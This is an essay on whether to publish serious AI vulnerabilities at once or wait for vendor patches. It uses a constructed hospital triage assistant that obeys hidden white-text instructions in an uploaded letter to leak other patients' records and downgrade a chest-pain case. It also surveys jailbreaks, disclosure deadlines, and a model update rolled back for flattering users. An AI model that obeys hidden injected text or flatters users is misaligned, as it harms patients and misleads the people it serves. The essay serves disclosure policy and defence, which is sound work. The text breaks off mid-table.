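# Publishing a serious AI vulnerability at once or waiting for the vendor's patch

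## The decision, the options and the kinds of AI flaw

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw so that somebody can fix it or guard against it. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the company that made the product, the organisations that run it, or the public. People disagreed about whom to tell long before computers existed. Nineteenth-century locksmiths argued over whether to publish the weaknesses of locks or keep them within the trade. In software, most vendors want researchers to report flaws privately before publishing them, while many prominent researchers have favoured publishing everything early. AI systems also have flaws that nobody knows how to remove completely, and flaws that do harm without any attacker.

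In a constructed example, a hospital uses an AI triage assistant that reads what patients write and upload and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The software company that sells the assistant to this and other hospitals built it on a language model rented from an AI developer. A researcher uploads a referral letter containing a line of white text on a white background, which a nurse would not see. The assistant processes the hidden line as an instruction, prints parts of other patients' records, and rates a patient with chest pain as non-urgent. The researcher must decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

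### Terms and people

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to cause harm its makers did not intend to allow. CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines it more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Everyone at the hospital knows that one patient may not read another's records, and that is a security policy even if it was never written down.

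An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case the doctored letter. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects patients only once it reaches their hospital's system. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists, so the triage flaw is a zero-day when the researcher finds it.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known flaws. Each entry has a number, so a vendor, a hospital and a researcher can be sure they mean the same flaw. More than 530 organisations can issue these numbers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Many organisations scan their networks for missing patches with tools that depend on databases built around CVE entries, and CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that these organisations can overlook a patch without a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational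 Rules* (2026) require no particular disclosure policy, so having a number does not settle when to publish.

The researcher is the finder. The vendor is the company or project that can fix the flaw. In the example, this could be either the company that sells the assistant or the developer of the underlying model. The hospital is the operator. It can install a patch, change a setting or switch the assistant off, but it did not write the software. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps when they disagree. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. Patients and nurses are the users, who usually have the most to lose and the least power to fix the flaw. The last group is attackers, who read whatever the others publish.

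Whom to tell first depends on whether the flaw is in the product or in one instance of it, a distinction CERT/CC makes. If this hospital gave the assistant far more access to records than the vendor recommends, the leak may exist only here, and the hospital can fix it. If every copy ships with that access, every hospital that bought the assistant has the same problem, and telling only one of them leaves the others exposed.

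### The options

CERT/CC describes disclosure as two questions that everyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking: what to do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when. The options range from saying nothing to publishing everything.

| Option | Who learns of the flaw | What they learn | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | No one else | Nothing | Never, unless someone else finds it |
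| Tell only the vendor, with no date | The vendor | Everything | When the vendor chooses, if ever |
| Tell the vendor, with a deadline | The vendor, then everyone | Everything, or nearly so | After the patch, or on the deadline |
| Announce that a flaw exists | Everyone | Which product has a serious flaw | At once |
| Publish a defence without the attack | Operators and users | What to switch off or change | At once, or later |
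| Publish everything | Everyone | The flaw and usually a working exploit | At once |

Telling nobody is an option, and CERT/CC calls it perfectly reasonable in many situations, such as when the product has already reached the end of its life. It is hard to defend in the hospital case, because the assistant is used daily and the people who could repair it don't know about the flaw.

Telling only the vendor is more common than it may sound. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, notes that most bug bounty programmes, in which vendors pay for reports, still leave publication to the vendor's discretion. Some AI programmes go further. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic for reports about weapons-related outputs. Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has already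 resolved. A researcher who signs such an agreement gives up most of the disclosure options before finding any flaw.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a patch is released or an agreed or announced date arrives. The deadline is the date on which the researcher will publish even if no patch exists. The embargo is the period in which those who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret. Many people still say "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the phrase because vendors use it to accuse finders of irresponsibly publishing without a patch, and finders use it to accuse vendors of irresponsibly taking too long to make one.

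Partial options lie between secrecy and full disclosure, which means publishing all details as early as possible. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, they are meant to slow attackers down long enough for a fix to be developed and installed, while telling users enough to protect themselves. In the hospital example, the researcher could announce only that the triage assistant has a serious flaw. Or, without showing anyone the letter, the researcher could advise hospitals to switch off document uploads and have a nurse check every rating.

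Deciding whether to publish at once or wait therefore involves two separate choices: when to publish and how much detail to include. An early notice can contain very little detail, while a later one can be anything from a full account to a single line in a vendor's release notes. A researcher can also combine publishing at once with waiting. For example, the researcher might send the vendor the complete letter on Monday, tell hospitals on Tuesday to disable uploads, and publish the explanation months later without the exact wording of the hidden text.

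The audience for a disclosure also varies. CERT/CC says a public notice may be unnecessary if a product has few users and the vendor contacts all of them. The vendor of a triage assistant can list the hospitals that use it but probably can't identify their patients.

Disclosure is meant to make someone act, so a notice still needs enough detail to act on. A hospital can do nothing with a notice that AI triage tools have security problems. It can act on advice to switch off document uploads, but attackers can also use that advice to work out where to start looking.

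Even reporting privately can take effort. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that 36% of the 264 AI vendors they examined had no public channel for vulnerability reports. Other vendors may have several, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out which to use. Three of the 12 reporting systems they compared accepted anonymous reports.

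### Who can fix what

How a fix reaches users depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the vendor's own servers, so one change there protects every user. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that Microsoft patched CVE-2026-24301, a flaw in one of its AI products, on its servers on August 18, 2026. Customers have nothing to install after such a fix, but they may still need to hear about the flaw, because a hospital that never learns of a leak has no reason to check whether someone used it.

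An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download. Its developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines. A hospital might choose such a model to keep patient records inside the building. That hospital must then replace its own copy when a flaw turns up. An attacker can keep the old version and study it indefinitely.

The kind of flaw matters just as much. The simplest kind is an ordinary software bug in an AI product. For example, a patient might be able to open someone else's file by changing a number in the assistant's web address. This bug doesn't involve the model, the vendor can patch the code, and harm generally requires an attacker or a nosy user. Vendors readily accept reports of such bugs. The policies that Piao and colleagues read mentioned unauthorised data access nine times, each time as a valid subject for a report.

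The hospital's problem is prompt injection, in which text hidden in material an AI system reads makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker has to write the text, but an innocent person can deliver it, as when a patient uploads a letter from somebody else. A language model receives its maker's instructions and the contents of the letter as one stream of words. According to the standard description of this weakness, which CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces, the model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

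The developer can make the attack less reliable, but the surest protection comes from whoever decides what the assistant can access. In the example, the vendor or the hospital can restrict the assistant to the current patient's record, so that a hidden sentence cannot extract anyone else's. The altered advice is harder to prevent, because the assistant has to read the letter to do its job.

Prompt injection flaws can get CVE numbers. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 29 vulnerabilities of this type, including one from November 2026 that let users make a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. Vendors mostly accept reports of prompt injection too, though the evidence is thin. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 14 vendor policies mentioned prompt injection, and ten of those counted it as a valid report.

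A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the victims are usually people outside the conversation. The model's developer can retrain the model or add filters, but people disagree about whether that fixes the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold that companies can usually repair a bypass once they know of it, whereas Google warns, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that full mitigation "may be completely infeasible". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a fix, since blocking one known bypass is much easier than blocking all of them.

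The reporting rules reflect that doubt. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. The CVE Program advises against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. The rule does not mention AI models, but on a plain reading it would keep most jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to their competitors, so the finder has to tell each company.

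AI systems can leak data in two ways. When an assistant hands over another user's data, as at the hospital, the vendor or operator can usually cut off its access. When a model repeats private text memorised during training, the data is in the model itself, so the developer must retrain the model or filter its output. Attackers can search for such text, and ordinary users can come across it by accident. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models, argues that memorisation is a statistical behaviour of models and that CVE entries belong to applications and frameworks. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in this view, but the CVE Program's own AI working group leans towards a similar one. It stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

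A behavioural flaw is a harmful tendency that a model shows without any attacker, so strictly it is not a vulnerability. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), that it had rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it overly flattering. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could withdraw the update for everyone. In a hospital, an assistant might rate a patient as less urgent whenever the patient apologises for wasting the staff's time. The developer can change the model, and the hospital can stop relying on it. Publishing such a flaw gives an attacker little, so a case for delay would have to rest on some other harm.

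### Flaws in AI and flaws found with AI

A vulnerability in an AI system is different from a software vulnerability that someone found with an AI system, but the two are easy to confuse because the same companies appear in both. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* govern what those companies do when they find flaws in other people's software. In the hospital case, the flaw is in an AI product, and the companies behind that product receive the report.

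The decision concerns flaws in AI systems. Evidence about flaws found with AI is also relevant because it shows how soon someone else may find the same flaw, and secrecy protects less if others are about to learn of the flaw anyway. The number of reported flaws has grown. By August 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers that year, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a GitHub employee believed this was an annual record for any issuer. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a response to the prospect that AI companies will find flaws faster than the existing process can handle them.

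These figures need some care because some of the reports now reaching developers are wrong, and a large number of discoveries does not show how often two people make the same one. The figures also describe software in general. An AI tool that searches code might well find the bug in the triage assistant's web address, but finding the hidden line in the letter takes no access to the code, only someone willing to try different sentences on the assistant.

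## The argument for publishing at once

If anyone with patience can find the hidden line in the referral letter, keeping quiet about it may protect the hospital's patients less than it seems to. This is the oldest part of the case for full disclosure. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Charles Tomlinson answered people who feared that discussing weak locks openly would teach dishonesty. He wrote that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". The modern argument adds four premises, about users, vendors, buyers and rights.

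### Where the view comes from

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor quietly. Later, CERT/CC checked such reports, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix existed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that vendors had no reason to hurry under this system, because nothing became public before the fix. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many flaws stayed open for years.

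Bugtraq grew out of that frustration. Scott Chasin founded the mailing list in 1993 so that anyone could post a flaw and discuss what to do about it, according to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*. Rauch (1999) wrote in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that the theory behind the list was that nobody can improve security without understanding the existing problems. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, the company that ran the list. Its chief technology officer, Elias Levy, said in ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* that in ten years full disclosure had moved "from an extreme point of view to the accepted point of view". The same article also quotes Marcus Ranum, who thought the practice was creating armies of "script kiddies", people who attack with tools they could not have written.

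The best-known statement of the opposing view came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed researchers for helping people write five computer worms that had spread within a year. Each worm used a flaw for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions, and some even reused the published file names and code. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish only which products the flaw affected, what damage it could do and how users could protect themselves. He compared publishing exploits to yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there actually was a fire.

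Culp's evidence supports his conclusion less well than he suggested, because it bears on how much detail to publish and tells us little about when to publish. He also wrote that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. The worms therefore hit people who had not installed a patch. Waiting for the patch before publishing would not have saved them, though withholding the working exploits might have.

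Len Rose and John Cartwright started the Full Disclosure list in July 2002, partly because some readers found Bugtraq's moderators too strict. It carried zero-days and exploit code when many vendors had no address for reports. Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of AI vendors still had none. The list collected more than 91,500 posts in 12 years, and Fyodor (2014), in *Full Disclosure Mailing List*, recalled legal threats from both vendors and researchers. Cartwright closed it in March 2014 after a researcher demanded that he delete a large amount of material, but Fyodor restarted it within days.

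People still cite Schneier's 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* as the short version of the case. But the full disclosure movement was less absolute than its name suggests. Bugtraq encouraged people to notify vendors before posting details, according to Rauch. In 2001 Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, condemned the distribution of easy-to-use exploits, and made an exception for critical systems that nobody can easily fix, such as air traffic control. Publishing everything today without telling the vendor is a more extreme position than either Bugtraq or Schneier defended.

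### Premise 1: attackers may already know

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it. Rauch wrote that attackers often have an exploit for months or years before the vendor learns of the flaw. He had also seen exploits appear after a flaw was privately reported but before it was patched, and took this as a sign that someone else eventually finds most flaws. If he was right, secrecy keeps only the victims from knowing about the flaw. How often two people find the same flaw can be measured, but Rauch gave no figures.

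"Attackers may know" could mean that one spy agency knows of a flaw or that anyone with a laptop does. The difference matters in Schneier's own model of the problem. He imagined a graph of danger over time, called the area under the curve the window of exposure, and said the aim was to minimize it. The danger rises as more people learn of a flaw, and it rises by orders of magnitude once somebody writes a tool that automates the attack, because people without skill can then use it. A flaw that three attackers exploit quietly for a year might do less harm than one that thousands exploit for a week.

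Defenders of full disclosure have two replies. The first is that publishing a flaw does not always lead to a wave of attacks. Rauch described a flaw in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines open to attack. It was published together with an exploit, but relatively few attacks followed, and patches came quickly. This is one case against Culp's five cases, and Rauch admitted that nobody could say what would have happened without publication.

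The other, newer reply is that secrecy is less safe than it used to be, because AI lets more people find flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a developer's account of using AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch, after learning only roughly what the flaw was about.

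The second story supports both sides. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, an embargo can fail as soon as anyone drops a hint. But in that case a vague public warning also gives attackers much of what they need, so announcing a flaw before users can act is more dangerous than it was in 1999.

In the hospital case, anyone who has read about prompt injection could think of hiding instructions in a letter. Secrecy now protects only the fact that this assistant follows such instructions and can access other patients' records. Whether that is worth protecting depends on whether anyone is already trying the attack, which the vendor might be able to tell from its logs.

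### Premise 2: users who know can protect themselves

A warning can be useful before a patch exists. Rauch said that postings to the disclosure lists contained workarounds and homemade patches even more often than exploits. A workaround can be simple. Code Red, one of the worms on Culp's list, attacked Microsoft's web server through a feature that many sites did not use. MSDN Magazine's *Lessons Learned from Sircam and Code Red* (2001) advised administrators to block it by removing two file types from the server's settings, which they could do without understanding the bug.

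Most people, however, do nothing with such news. Rich (2007) objected in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* that end users usually have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves and depend on the vendor for a fix. Code Red also supports this objection. Microsoft had released a patch in June 2001 and the worm was in the headlines for weeks, but only about half of the affected servers had the patch by August 1, according to estimates in Schneier on Security's *The Real Lesson of Code Red*. Even some of Microsoft's own systems were infected.

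Culp added that even people who do act don't need the details. He wrote that an administrator doesn't need to know how to carry out an attack to apply the remedy, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin.

Advocates of full disclosure answer that people who cannot judge a flaw can hire someone who can, as they would take a car to a mechanic. Schneier gave Culp a better answer, arguing that without demonstration code nobody outside the vendor can check that a patch works. Skilled defenders therefore have a real use for the exploit, but that is not a reason to give it to everyone else on the same day.

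The hospital shows how much depends on who hears the news. Suppose the researcher publishes everything on a Friday evening.

Very few patients read security announcements, but a patient with chest pain who reads about the vulnerability can ignore the assistant's rating and phone an ambulance. She can also refuse to upload a letter that someone else gave her, which protects her own rating from a hidden instruction. She can't protect her records that way, because a hidden instruction in a stranger's letter can extract them even if she has never used the assistant. She didn't choose the triage software, and changing hospitals would not remove her file from this one.

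A nurse can do more, and needs only a one-sentence warning to do it. He can read what patients wrote before looking at the rating, and call back anyone who mentions chest pain. But he can't see white text on a white page, and the hospital may have bought the assistant because the nurses had no time to read every message. Checking them all would take more staff, which only a manager can provide. He can do nothing about the leak of records.

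The IT staff can stop both harms. They can disable uploads, restrict the assistant to the current patient's record if the product has such a setting, or switch it off and send everyone to the telephone line. They can also search the logs for answers that contained someone else's data. They are the only people at the hospital with a use for the doctored letter, which lets them test whether their workaround works. On a Friday evening, though, perhaps one of them is on call, and switching the assistant off before a busy weekend means longer waits for sick people. Attackers get the letter at the same time and don't have to weigh such consequences before using it.

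So the premise holds for the IT staff, partly for the nurse, and hardly at all for the patient. It also supports only warning the people who can act, which is narrower than publishing. Those who can do the most are employed at a limited number of hospitals, and the vendor has a list of them. If the vendor passes on the warning, they can act without a public notice. If it refuses, a public notice may be the only way to reach them all, because the researcher has no such list. For a product that thousands of strangers have downloaded, no complete list exists.

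The argument for publishing at once applies less well to safeguard bypasses, because the likely victims may never have used the model. They have no feature to switch off, and knowing about the bypass doesn't help them protect themselves.

### Premise 3: vendors fix faster when the public is watching

Schneier argued in a 2007 essay that a flaw mostly harms a product's users and costs its vendor little, so the vendor tends to treat it as a public relations problem. In his account, vendors ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, called those announced without details "theoretical", and started fixing flaws only when researchers published complete details. Schneier took part in the dispute, so it helps that economists have tested the claim.

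*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the main test of whether disclosure changes how long vendors take to release patches. It combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate the chance that a patch appears at a given moment if it has not appeared before. It compares that chance for flaws the public knew about and flaws it did not, allowing for other differences such as severity.

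*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, a 2006 conference paper by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version gives the increase as nearly two and a half times. For example, if a vendor working in private had a 10% chance of finishing a patch in any given week, the patch would take ten weeks on average. Raising that chance by 137%, to about 24%, would cut the average wait to just over four weeks.

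Researchers chose which flaws to publish, so the public and private flaws differed from the start. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, without any adjustment and found that published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. This is probably because researchers tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. The benefit of disclosure therefore appears only after a statistical correction, which may have missed other factors. For example, attacks could have prompted both the publication of a flaw and the vendor's hurry to fix it.

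By 2001 CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days before it published, so many vendors in the study that received a private report knew that the flaw would be made public. The study may therefore understate the effect of publicity on a vendor that would otherwise face no deadline. It also found that vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC did not handle, which suggests that a competent intermediary speeds up repairs too.

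A faster patch does not always protect users sooner. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper from the same research group, examined attacks as well as patches. A patch that comes a month sooner is no gain if attacks come two months sooner. Users also have to install the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes later research in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied.

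Flaws shared by several vendors are harder still to handle. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affect products of several organisations that issue CVE numbers. Fixes came out a median of four days after disclosure, but the median gap between the first vendor's patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. If one company's language model runs inside ten hospital products, publicity may speed up the first vendor's patch but leave the tenth vendor's customers exposed for months.

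None of these studies covers AI models. A faster patch might matter more for a hosted model than it did for the software of 2001, because users don't have to install anything. It might matter less for an open-weight model. Public pressure also can't produce a complete patch for prompt injection if nobody knows how to make one.

Public pressure has limits even when a flaw can be patched. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an article in which Melissa Hathaway argues that AI is upsetting the balance between finding and fixing flaws. A vendor that receives more reports than its engineers can handle might fix the publicised flaw first, but other flaws, which may be more dangerous, then wait longer. Rushing can also produce bad patches. Even Schneier complained in 2001 that many patches were sloppy and poorly tested.

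A more basic objection is that a vendor may hurry just as much if it knows publication is coming. Schneier conceded in 2007 that the threat of publishing is "almost as good as actually publishing it", but replied that the threat works only as long as researchers sometimes carry it out. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, follows similar reasoning in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm, but keeps the freedom to publish so that developers have a reason to fix the flaws. Schneier's reply is convincing, but it supports setting a firm deadline rather than publishing at once when the vendor is already working on the patch.

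### Premise 4: buyers who never learn of flaws cannot reward safer vendors

Companies make security only as good as customers know to ask for, according to Schneier on Security's *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008). The essay praises a Dutch court for holding that the harm to the chipmaker NXP came from selling a flawed chip and not from an article about the flaw. In his earlier reply to Culp, Schneier gave an example of what buyers face when the details of a flaw are withheld. The researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting video but kept the details to himself for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the attack theoretical, and potential buyers could only choose whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

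This premise concerns the market over years, so a few months' delay hardly affects it. A hospital choosing a triage assistant next spring learns as much if a flaw is published in January, after the patch, as it would if the flaw were published in December, before the patch. It might learn more, because the later account can include how long the vendor took to fix the flaw. Counting published flaws can also mislead buyers, because a vendor that invites researchers in and publishes what they find will look worse than a competitor whose product nobody has tested.

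The premise does rule out leaving publication to the vendor for good, as most bug bounty programmes do, because buyers then see only the flaws that vendors choose to disclose. A hospital that signs a five-year contract next week has a good reason to want the news now, though a short statement that the product has a serious unpatched flaw would be enough to make it delay signing.

Other developers also learn from published flaws. Rauch believed that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a space than will fit, and that new exploits of them had slowed "to a trickle". Two years later Code Red spread through a buffer overrun. Publication may have taught many programmers, but evidently not enough of them, and they would have learned the same lesson if the flaws had been published after the patch.

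### Premise 5: people have a right to know of the risks they bear

The argument also holds that users are wronged when the researcher and the vendor hide a flaw from them. A hospital that relies on a leaking assistant would be wronged even if no attacker ever exploited the leak. Unlike the other premises, this one is not about results, so better figures could not overturn it. Tomlinson wrote of "fair play to those who might suffer by ignorance", and Schneier said in 2007 that he did not want to live in a world where companies could knowingly sell him software full of holes.

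But the other hospitals have a claim too. If the researcher publishes the letter so that one hospital can exercise its right to know, attackers can use it against hospitals that have not yet heard. The people who bear this extra risk did not agree to it. Tomlinson mentioned the public alarm over watered-down London milk and said that exposing the fraud had taught buyers to be careful. However, patients have no way to check a triage assistant more carefully, as buyers could check their milk the next morning.

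One reply is that a right to know that the assistant leaks records does not obviously include a right to the exact words that make it leak. The kind of notice Culp accepted, which names the product, the possible damage and the protection, would satisfy most of the claim, and nothing in the right requires users to wait for a patch before they get it. The vendor can deny such a notice, as Intel did, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help by checking the flaw and vouching for it without publishing the exploit. Telling patients raises further questions, because some news about medical care is harmful in itself.

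### When the argument is strongest

The case for publishing at once is strongest when attacks are already under way, because Premise 1 is then known to be true. Keeping the exploit secret still helps keep other attackers out, but the people under attack need to know about the vulnerability immediately. If the vendor's logs show strangers uploading doctored letters and receiving other patients' records, every hospital that uses the assistant needs to know before the patch is ready.

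The argument for publishing at once is also strong when an effective workaround exists and the people who hear of it can apply it. Removing two file types stopped Code Red, and disabling uploads would stop the doctored letters. But the workaround can't be too disruptive for people to use. A small clinic with no other way to sort its patients may keep the assistant running no matter what the notice recommends.

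The remaining case is a vendor that has refused to act. Waiting normally gives the vendor time to write a patch, but here no patch is coming. In July 2026 the AI security company Mindgard published a flaw in Cursor, an AI coding tool, that in its words nobody seemed interested in fixing. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* calls full disclosure "the only protection left" in its subtitle. Mindgard sells security testing and gains from the attention, but as Schneier said of such companies in 2001, a selfish motive does not make the information bad. The refusal needs checking, though. A vendor that rejects a report in writing has refused, but one that has not answered after two days may only be slow.

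## The argument for waiting, and why waiting needs a deadline

A vendor that is only slow may still produce a patch, and the hospital's patients may be safer if the doctored letter stays private until it does. This case for coordinated disclosure depends on all four of these premises: publication gives the flaw to attackers who would not have found it, most users cannot defend themselves before a patch, the vendor will use the time to write one, and the flaw will stay secret until then. If the vendor does nothing with the time, for example, patients remain at risk for months without any benefit.

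### Publication gives the flaw to new attackers

An attacker today has to suspect that the triage assistant follows hidden instructions and then try sentences until one works. Once the researcher publishes the letter, an attacker only has to copy it.

But Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference to what attackers can do, because its reports usually describe only one link in a chain of exploits. An attacker must still find the other links and make the whole chain reliable, and anyone able to do that could probably build a similar chain from other bugs.

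That argument works for flaws that take skill to exploit. Project Zero adds that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer the ones that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic bugs. The hidden line in the letter needs almost no further work, so the premise is stronger for the hospital than for the bugs Project Zero usually reports. Harder flaws are also becoming easier to exploit. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how language models have changed the search for vulnerabilities, describes a test in which an open-weight model developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out.

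The review also measured how soon attacks follow publication. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30% entered on the day of the record or earlier, so attackers did not need the public record for at least those flaws. Publication may have helped attackers use the rest, but CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, so some of those attacks may also have started earlier. Because the figures leave out flaws that nobody attacked, they don't show how likely publication is to lead to an attack.

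### Most users cannot defend themselves before a patch

At the hospital, the IT staff could block the attack, a nurse could partly work around it and a patient could do very little. Events in October 2026 suggest that even professionals struggle to respond. PHP, the open-source language behind a large share of the world's websites, had two critical flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell. They let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day the patches came out, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. Without a patch, they would have been just as confused and had nothing to install.

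They could still have defended their sites without a patch by switching them off. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. A government can do without some web pages for an afternoon, but a hospital would have to accept longer waits, so it would want to be fairly sure that an attack was likely.

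A better objection is that some organisations can protect users who cannot protect themselves. A hosting company can test a workaround on thousands of sites at once, and a security company can write a filter that blocks the malicious traffic. These organisations need to hear about the flaw before the public does, but telling more people privately makes the secret harder to keep.

### The vendor will use the time to fix the flaw

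Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade reporting flaws and letting vendors decide when to publish. They write that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. The team gives no figures for those years and has its own policy to defend. But one case, involving PHP, is documented in the vendor's own account.

A developer found the first signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024, while fixing another problem found by an outside audit. According to PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team drafted several fixes. Some would have broken existing programs, some might have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and some required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Nobody had shown that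 the flaw allowed an attack, so other work came first, and the fix stalled and restarted for months.

On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code through the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. From then on, the fix was the Foundation's top security priority. The patches came out 71 days later, on October 21.

Schneier argued that vendors are slow because flaws cost them little, but PHP's developers cared about the flaw and got stuck. They acted because they learned in private that the attack had been proven to work and that outsiders knew about it. A good private report can therefore create some pressure by itself. But a vendor with no deadline can go on comparing imperfect fixes for years, and AI vendors have many to compare. For example, every restriction on what the triage assistant may read makes it less useful to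 the nurses.

An AI vendor may also need to be convinced that a breach happened. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI that a prompt injection had exposed other users' health data in ChatGPT. OpenAI accepted the report as top priority, paid $2,000 and fixed the flaw only after somebody reopened the report threads. Uzonyi, who gives the only account of the case, calls part of the difficulty "hallucination–breach ambiguity". A language model can invent a convincing patient record, so a vendor that sees a leaked record has to check whether the patient is real.

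The argument for waiting assumes that the vendor will use the time to fix the vulnerability, but a vendor under no pressure often doesn't. A publication deadline keeps the vulnerability secret for a limited time and pushes the vendor to release a patch before then, to avoid the embarrassment of having an unpatched vulnerability made public.

### How the deadlines developed

The hacker and security consultant known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote an early version of the rule, called RFPolicy, in 2000. Under this policy, the finder should publish if the vendor didn't reply within five working days. If the vendor replied and had workable reasons for a delay, the finder should wait and help to reproduce the bug. This dealt with vendors that ignored reports, but it set no date for the patch, so a vendor that kept replying could keep asking for more time.

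Later rules set a deadline for the patch. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days by default and sometimes extends that. Transluce sets a limit of 60 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120. Project Zero allows 90 days, which *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* describes as the figure the industry has largely converged on. The post also suggests 180 days for industrial and embedded systems and 30 for teams that release software continuously. By that scale, a triage assistant on the vendor's own servers would get about 30 days and an implanted device about 180.

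The newest change, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), will cut the time vendors get from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting January 1, 2027. Anthropic's reason is that another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Anthropic sells models that can find such bugs, and the policy covers flaws it finds in other people's software. Vendors whose products are hard to update can still negotiate more time.

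### How the 90+30 rule works

Under Project Zero's current rule, the vendor has 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch; otherwise, the team publishes them on day 90. A vendor that commits to a patch within a further 14 days can ask for a grace period, and the team then publishes the details on day 120. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, with three days of grace.

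The cases with patches on days 47 and 83 are Project Zero's own examples, and the others follow from the same rule.

| What the vendor does | When the details come out | Time users have to install the patch first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on day 47 | Day 77 | 30 days |
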